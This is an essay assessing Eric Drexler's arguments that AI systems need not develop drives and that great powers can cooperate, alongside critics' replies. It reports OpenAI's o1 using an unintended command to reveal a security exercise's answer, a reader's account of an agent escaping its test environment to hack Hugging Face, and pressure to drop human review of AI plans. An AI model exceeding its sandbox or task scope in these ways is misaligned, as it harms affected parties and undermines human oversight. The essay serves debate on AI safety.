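The old title was broader than the essay, since both versions say that AI systems can pursue goals. Drexler makes the narrower scope explicit in "Boundary Markers". He claims that survival drives don't emerge by default from current methods, and that people can organise highly capable AI so that they can still steer it. He says he is not claiming that instrumental convergence arguments are wrong, that AI development is free of risk, or that capable systems are automatically safe. In the new part, he also argues about which side has the burden of proof.

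The change from selective pressures to deployment patterns is small but useful, because it draws attention to what people do with a model after training, such as leaving it to run for days with a memory and a broad instruction. But the revision adds no new account of how training shapes goals, which is where the opposing argument is strongest.

### Success and drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares made that argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they consider what an AI would need to cure a disease. Some simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's, but they expect that curing ageing would take a system that makes plans, runs experiments and keeps going when they fail. AI companies want systems that can solve such problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training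 them to succeed will also train them to persist, even if nobody asks for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the resulting drives may not match the task. Evolution gave people desires for hot meals and attractive partners, which helped them leave descendants. Once people were clever enough, they invented birth control but kept the desires. An AI might similarly acquire habits that help in training but lead it away from the task when it becomes more capable.

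Both sides agree that developers select for task performance, so Drexler's point about survival doesn't answer this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that having drives is the best way to succeed at hard tasks, whether or not survival is part of the training objective.

Their best evidence is an incident with OpenAI's model o1 in a computer security exercise. The machine o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and o1 started it with a command that revealed the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to hack. The incident is good evidence that training for success produces persistence, and that a system with a small task may use means nobody intended. It also weakens Drexler's old argument that bounded tasks don't give rise to instrumental goals. But o1 was still pursuing the target people had given it, so the incident supports the first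 formula above without settling the second.

The comparison with evolution has a similar gap. People had the same few needs in every generation, so fixed desires served them well. Training gives a general AI model a different goal with each task and rewards it for pursuing that goal, which should favour the ability to follow instructions over a fixed desire. But it might not do so perfectly, and a system that is good at pursuing arbitrary goals has much of what it would need to pursue a bad one.

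The philosopher Maarten Boudry sided with Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, part of a dispute with three researchers who had warned about AI that evolves. Boudry had developed similar arguments about domestication with Simon Friederich before he came across Drexler's essay. He quotes Drexler on selection and on compound systems, which are applications that developers assemble from several models, tools and ordinary programs. From these he concludes that a language model only appears to deceive, because unlike a deceiver in biology, it has no stake in its own survival or reproduction.

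Boudry goes further than Drexler here, but this doesn't help his argument much. If an AI agent's false reports lead a company to make a bad decision, the company loses money whether or not the agent had a biological interest in the outcome. He is more convincing when he says that evolution in the wild could eventually produce AI with real drives, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves.

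His readers objected that agents had already changed the situation. One wrote that AI systems had gone from having no goals to pursuing them for about an hour, and that this span was growing quickly. Another cited an incident in which, by the reader's account, an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face over a weekend. If that account is right, a system can do serious damage without any goal beyond its task, so Boudry's argument that it has no deeper desires offers little reassurance.

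### Agents that work for longer

Developers now routinely run general models as agents that use tools and revise their own plans, and they often divide a project among several agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported in November on the "time horizon" of such models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

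The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

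These results fit Shah's forecast that integrated systems would take over harder and harder tasks. They also support part of Soares's argument, because a model can't finish a long project without recovering from setbacks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model has a goal of its own. METR gives each model tasks with a definite end, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. A high score shows that a model can keep to a target, but researchers would need a different test to learn whether it would keep to that target after someone changed its instructions.

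Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, this is a practical reason to let people choose between plans, as Drexler proposes. But he wants people to keep that choice at every level of AI capability, so his argument can't depend on a weakness that may soon disappear.

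As Drexler expected, developers divide large jobs among agents with different roles. But general models do most of the work, as Ngo expected. The planner and the critic, for example, can be copies of one model with different instructions. People can read the instructions and the messages between the agents, but they can't tell from these how the model inside each agent reaches its decisions.

### Which technical objections remain

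Drexler succeeds most clearly against Ngo's argument from the precedent of human intelligence. He gives a specific reason why AI development might turn out differently, and general models that wait for instructions are at least consistent with it. He also answers Ngo's worry about the overseer reasonably: in a structured agency architecture people choose the plan, so no single AI system needs that authority. This answer depends on people keeping that role when competitors are moving faster.

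The evidence on Ngo's objection to training in simulated worlds has shifted twice. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo offered to drop one of his objections if researchers took supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, seriously as a route to general AI. Language models came close to meeting that condition, because they get most of their knowledge by predicting existing text. Developers then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' mathematics and coding, which revived the worry about what systems learn by trial and error. Drexler replies that rewards only adjust a model's parameters and are not something the model seeks. This is true of the training process, but it doesn't settle what the trained model will pursue.

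Drexler has largely conceded Ngo's point that services needing the same abilities would share one general system. He has also conceded that his argument from complexity is now much weaker. He still claims that people can give a general system narrow roles, which is more about how people use AI than how they build it.

Shah's objections have fared better. He warned that closer integration would make systems harder to understand. In Drexler's newer design, people inspect plans and results, but the models themselves are no easier to understand. Shah also worried that systems would develop unintended aims. On Drexler's account, selection makes survival for its own sake less likely to emerge by default, but it doesn't rule out other unintended aims.

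Drexler also does not address Shah's case of a system that keeps learning and planning while in use. He accepts that future systems will benefit from lasting memories and accumulated skills, but says they can have these without a continuous "self" that wants to preserve itself. The system Shah described would not need such a self to carry out a bad plan, only a memory to store the plan and enough time to act on it.

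## Competition, cooperation and readers' verdicts, 2024–2026

Drexler's answers to the technical objections assume that people will keep choosing between plans even when a competitor could move faster by leaving people out. In a series of *AI Prospects* articles between July 2024 and May 2025, he argued that AI will also give rival powers good reasons to cooperate. In his view, rapid growth will make it less worthwhile to fight for a larger share of the world's resources, no government can be confident of winning an AI race, and better verification and defence will make it safe to keep an agreement.

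### What a larger share is worth

The argument from growth goes back to a talk by Drexler (2018), *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, about what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. He developed it in a 2024 article of the same title. "Paretotopia" is his term for a range of futures that leave every major party better off than today. Enormous growth in resources would let both sides in a conflict gain, whereas with fixed resources one side can gain only what the other loses. If the two sides fought over the shares, they could lose the growth.

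Drexler doesn't say how risky a grab for more would have to be before it stopped paying, but this is easy to work out. Suppose that two rivals hold half of the world's resources each, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold. If they split the new total equally, each will have 1,000 times what it has now. If one of them takes 90%, it will have 1,800 times. Let q be the chance that a bid for 90% fails and leaves the bidder at today's level. The bid is worth making if

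(1 − q) × u(1,800) + q × u(1) > u(1,000),

where u(x) is the value of having x times today's resources.

Drexler mostly uses logarithmic utility, on which every doubling is worth the same. The bid then stops paying once q exceeds about 8%. If utility is linear, so that every extra unit is worth the same, the threshold is about 44%. The same calculation for smaller amounts of growth gives these thresholds:

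| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Tenfold | 20% | 47% |
| Hundredfold | 11% | 45% |
| Thousandfold | 8% | 44% |

Most of the effect comes from the first tenfold increase, so the argument holds even if growth is less extreme than Drexler imagines. But it depends on something like logarithmic utility. With linear utility, a rival with a 60% chance of success should still make the bid, however large the growth.

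Drexler adds that the rivals must face, in effect, a single decision about a very large expansion. If the growth instead comes as ten doublings, with a new decision each time and a failed bid losing only that round's growth, the logarithmic threshold in each round is about 46%, compared with 8% for a single decision. Governments usually decide in small steps, so for the lower threshold to apply they would have to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision.

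He also points out that logarithmic utility isn't quite realistic. It treats a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care far more about the first. This helps his case if the rivals want resources for consumption, since people who are about to become vastly richer would care even less about the final doubling.

Governments also want resources for power, which is relative. If one of two equal rivals cares only about the ratio between their resources, equal growth is worth nothing to it because the ratio stays at 1. Taking 90% of the combined resources would raise the ratio to 9. The abundance argument is therefore a good answer to greed, but it does little about fear or ambition. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" and treats it as part of the wider problem of security.

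### Racing without confidence

Drexler's argument about fear starts from uncertainty. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, because new algorithms keep upsetting forecasts and AI increasingly speeds up its own development. States also don't know what their rivals have stolen. The Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had access to critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. Even a state with better AI could not be sure how it would perform in a war against other AI, which might involve new kinds of weapons.

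If a state did become confident of winning, its rival might see defeat as a threat to its existence and attack first. Drexler's example is a nuclear explosion at high altitude off the enemy's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics far inland, including data centres, without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the enemy would not respond by bombing cities.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) independently reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions imply that the race is extremely dangerous. In their view, it would make it more likely that great powers go to war, that people lose control of the AI, and that liberal democracy is undermined.

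A state that doesn't expect to win a race may still join it, just to avoid being defenceless if its rival wins. Uncertainty about the rival makes that worry worse. Drexler recognises the problem in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), where he says that under such uncertainty, pursuing deterrence becomes indistinguishable in practice from pursuing superiority.

In the same article, Drexler illustrates the choice with numbers. If both powers cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, he lists each one's outcome as "±100?", which averages zero if the odds are even. He says well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate.

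The numbers don't quite support this, because they make the game a prisoner's dilemma. A state that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking dominance, so it should seek dominance. If the rival seeks dominance, cooperating brings −100, so seeking dominance is again the better choice.

Drexler's conclusion follows if a bid for dominance can fail even against a cooperative rival. Let f be the chance that it fails and costs the bidder 100. Cooperation is then the better reply to cooperation if

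100(1 − f) − 100f < 95,

which is true whenever f is above 2.5%. That is a very low bar, but it depends on Drexler's assumption that victory is worth only slightly more than sharing. He admits in a note that the small gap may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If victory were worth 200, the chance of failure would have to be above 35%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher that is not about Drexler, reaches a similar result from the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that winning the race is worth W, losing control costs D, and the winner loses control with probability p. If the other side has paused, building superintelligence is worthwhile only if

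p < W / (W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, and the hard part is making sure the other side has paused. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who took the opposite view in 2024. He wrote that any agreement would be unstable because either side could too easily break out and race to superintelligence.

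Drexler can't rely heavily on this reason for restraint, because if people can steer superintelligent AI as well as he thinks, p is low and a race looks more attractive to whoever expects to win. His strategic case therefore depends more on the danger of war the better his technical proposals work.

By 2026 many of those leading the AI race accepted that it was risky. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping had mentioned the loss of control in a speech. These statements are some evidence that the two sides share a fear, which an agreement would require, but not that either side would trust the other to keep one.

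### Verification and defence

Drexler's solution to the lack of trust begins with structured transparency. For example, two powers might install monitoring software in each other's weapons factories, after both have checked the code. The software could report whether a factory is making more missiles than the agreement allows, without revealing how the missiles work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools that would help, including automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors can ask and how often, and permissions that need several parties' consent. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) applies the same approach within countries, where it might detect preparations for bioterrorism without mass surveillance.

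Some secrecy would remain, which Drexler thinks is sometimes useful because a state that can't be sure of destroying its rival's forces is less likely to attack. But monitoring a known factory reveals nothing about a hidden one. Software is especially easy to hide, and factories that can quickly make defensive weapons may be able to make offensive ones just as quickly.

This is why he also needs strong defences. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he says it is misleading to ask whether a technology favours defence, because the question assumes that both sides deploy similar amounts of it. If it takes c defensive weapons to stop one attacking weapon, a defender with D weapons can stop A attackers as long as

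D > c × A.

Even if it takes five defensive weapons to stop one attacking weapon, a country with 10,000 defensive weapons could stop 2,000 attacking ones. Verification keeps the number of attacking weapons small and AI-enabled production makes the number of defensive weapons large, so defence could win even where attack has the advantage weapon for weapon.

In support, Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others into arming. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI can create both conditions.

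This is a good reason to expect more from defence than current weapons suggest, but it applies best to weapons that defenders can count and shoot down. An engineered virus might do terrible damage even if only one sample got through. Drexler replies that even if nobody could stop a pandemic, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent people from making the virus. He calls it a "simple truism" that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". But someone would have to position it everywhere, and he acknowledges that this much power to intervene could lead to a dystopia.

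Drexler doesn't expect governments to agree to any of this now. His plan is a "late pivot". Governments would keep competing while analysts worked out detailed alternatives, and would change course when the dangers became obvious. Defence companies would have little reason to resist, since they would get the contracts for the new systems. He thinks the change could take years, or only months if AI speeds it up.

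A power that recognises the benefits first might have to push the other towards them, which Drexler calls "coercive cooperation". He recommends warnings over threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. "If you attack us, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, because the speaker would do it anyway. A promise to use nuclear weapons if an ally is attacked is a threat, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would carry it out. Drexler reasons that a power can warn that an arms race may destroy both sides without promising to punish anyone.

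A warning from a country that is also building more weapons may sound much like a threat. Drexler says that a rival's rejection of mutual security suggests hostile intent if the rival understands that it is feasible. But the rival may doubt that the defences will work, and treating that doubt as hostility would make the race worse.

Timing is a bigger problem. In a note to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler predicts that secure software will be the first important capability to arrive, followed by structured transparency, greatly expanded production, and the rapid deployment of new systems. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on everything else. For a period, the powers could therefore mass-produce new weapons but would lack the defences that make an agreement safe. Wei Dai had asked in 2019 where the time to prepare defences would come from. The late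 pivot lets the powers plan in advance, but it doesn't remove this gap.

### Who has to prove what?

In the synthesis Drexler also uses an argument about the burden of proof. He accepts that intelligent machines could have human-like motives, but asks whether all sufficiently intelligent machines must have them. He calls the case for "must" handwaving, and contrasts it with specific differences in how evolution and developers select. If someone claims that

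every highly capable AI design is dangerous,

Drexler needs only one counterexample, a design that is both highly capable and safe, to refute the claim that intelligence by itself leads to disaster.

But a critic can make a weaker claim that is harder to answer. For the world to be safe, it isn't enough that a safe design exists. Either

every builder of highly capable AI chooses a safe design,

or other people can contain the builders who don't. Suppose that there are ten builders, and each independently has a 95% chance of choosing a safe design. The chance that all ten do so is only about 60%. Drexler therefore has a burden of proof too. He has to show that competition won't lead builders away from the safe designs, or that defences will be good enough to cope when it does.

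The pressure to remove people from decisions is the clearest case. A structured agency architecture depends on people to choose the plan. Suppose that the AI systems take time t to produce and carry out a plan, and people take time h to review it. A competitor that skips the review is faster by a factor of

(t + h) / t.

A competitor that skips a one-day review is about 11% faster when the AI's work takes nine days, but 25 times as fast when it takes an hour. Ngo had made a similar point in 2019, using the example of a chief executive who could no longer improve on the AI's strategy.

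Drexler could fairly reply that speed isn't the only thing that matters. People need to review only the important choices, AI systems acting as critics can help them do it faster, and a company that skips review may make an expensive mistake. For a decision that takes months to carry out, a day's delay makes almost no difference. But this reply is weakest where a quick response decides the outcome, as in trading or war, and where a bad decision harms someone other than the company that made it.

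The strategic articles help little here because they are mainly about great powers. An agreement between governments might remove some of the pressure on armies to hand over control, but companies would still compete with each other. Governments could require human review by law, and would be more willing to if they weren't afraid of falling behind. Even then, Drexler would need much of the cooperation that Ngo doubted in 2019 and that Shah gave a made-up probability of 5%.

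### Readers of the newsletter

Few readers have published a detailed response to *AI Prospects*. The fullest guide is Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), which appeared soon after Drexler's January synthesis. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, had read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade and discussed it with him. He writes that once he had absorbed Drexler's picture of future technology, many other perspectives felt hollow. He particularly values Drexler's attack on talking about "the AI" as one being, and the idea that safety can come from the design of a whole system as well as from its parts.

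Cotton-Barratt calls the strategic argument "strategic judo", because Drexler wants to change the situation so that powerful people will pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. He stresses that Drexler is showing people what they could build, rather than predicting how they will build AI or prescribing how they should. This is a fair description, and it explains why the burden-of-proof argument suits Drexler and why his work can feel incomplete to someone who wants to know what will happen.

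The guide includes a list of questions on which Drexler has little to say:

- When would people want agents, even if they had many powerful systems that weren't agents?
- If only a few companies can afford the largest models, how concentrated will economic power become?
- Which effects of AI will come first?
- How could a world with these capabilities go badly wrong?
- Where could people change the course of events, and what technical or policy work would help most?

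Cotton-Barratt grants that Drexler touches on several of these questions, and Drexler's predicted order of capabilities partly answers the third. The first two are more serious. The question about agents is close to what Ngo and Alexander asked in 2019, and without an answer to it, the service model can't show what people will choose. The question about concentration exposes a gap in the abundance argument. If two countries each become a thousand times richer, but a few companies own nearly all the new wealth, the countries may have less reason to fight while most of their citizens gain very little.

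On LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the 2019 debate, one participant in that debate said that Drexler leaves such questions out and ignores them when others raise them, which the commenter found inexplicable. Cotton-Barratt suggested that Drexler might see the questions as a distraction from his main message, or think other people could answer them better, but made clear that he was guessing. The complaint has at least one exception, since Drexler answered Shah by email in 2019.

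Other LessWrong commenters attacked the synthesis itself, which Cotton-Barratt had recommended as an introduction. One called it vague and full of large metaphors, and reported that an AI-detection program had flagged much of it as machine-written. Drexler had already included a note disclosing Claude's part in it. Another commenter went through it line by line and concluded it was "badly written slop".

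Some of the line-by-line criticism is unfair. The commenter objected to Drexler's statement that optimisation means minimising resource consumption, arguing that a salesman wants to maximise sales. But Drexler was writing about completing an assignment on time and within budget, where using fewer resources is better. The general complaint is more justified, because the synthesis condenses twenty-seven articles into short assertions, and a new reader has to follow the links to find the arguments. Cotton-Barratt took the reaction as good evidence that the synthesis was a bad place to start, and changed his recommendation.

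Drexler offers an explanation for why readers dismiss his ideas. In the synthesis he writes that complex ideas "almost always round to false" as they spread, because people drop the qualifications and critics then reject the simplified version. His main example is nanotechnology. He had proposed molecular machines that guide chemical reactions, but the popular version had tiny robots stacking single atoms like bricks, which chemists rightly called impossible. A LessWrong reader pointed out that Drexler had himself compared the process to a robotic arm taking tools from a conveyor belt, and another replied that the comparison was consistent with his account.

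The complaint explains some bad criticism, including the claim that Drexler thinks AI agents are impossible. But it doesn't apply to critics such as Ngo and Shah, who read him closely and still disagreed. Drexler also sometimes oversimplifies his own views, and he admits that the title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* leaves out important qualifiers.

When Cotton-Barratt posted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked why anyone should be interested in Drexler's predictions now. The commenter cited an assessment of seven futurists' 1995 predictions for the next thirty years or so, which ranked Drexler last. He had expected that by 2026 there would be advanced nanotechnology, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

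Another commenter replied that in 1986 Drexler had correctly predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, and that he had since almost entirely stopped predicting dates. Cotton-Barratt said he was asking people to see whether the arguments were useful, not to defer to Drexler. He added that if the 1995 predictions came true within the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two. The critic promised to eat a hat if more than one of them came true in that time. The critic's more important point was that Drexler's earlier arguments about the future had also been highly persuasive but had turned out badly wrong.

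The record is a good reason to distrust Drexler's dates, but it matters less for arguments that readers can check themselves, such as the one about bounded tasks. Drexler says in the synthesis that he doesn't know which possibilities will become real, or when. But parts of his strategy rest on forecasts, since the late pivot works only if secure software, verification and mass production arrive quickly enough and in roughly the right order. His forecasts about nanotechnology failed in much the same way, because he was better at showing what physics allows than at judging how long people would take to build it. He notes that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles in 2006 and called for a research programme, but that its report was soon forgotten.

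Other readers were more enthusiastic. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* had changed their thinking about existential risk from AI more than anything else since the release of ChatGPT. The commenter had just recommended Drexler's work to someone who was trying to control AI by dividing up its tasks. Scott Alexander, who had been unsure about the 2019 report when he reviewed it, later called it "one of the works of AI futurism that's aged the best" in a collection of links quoted on the wiki page *Eric Drexler*. He also pointed readers to the new Substack, but gave no verdict on its case for cooperation.
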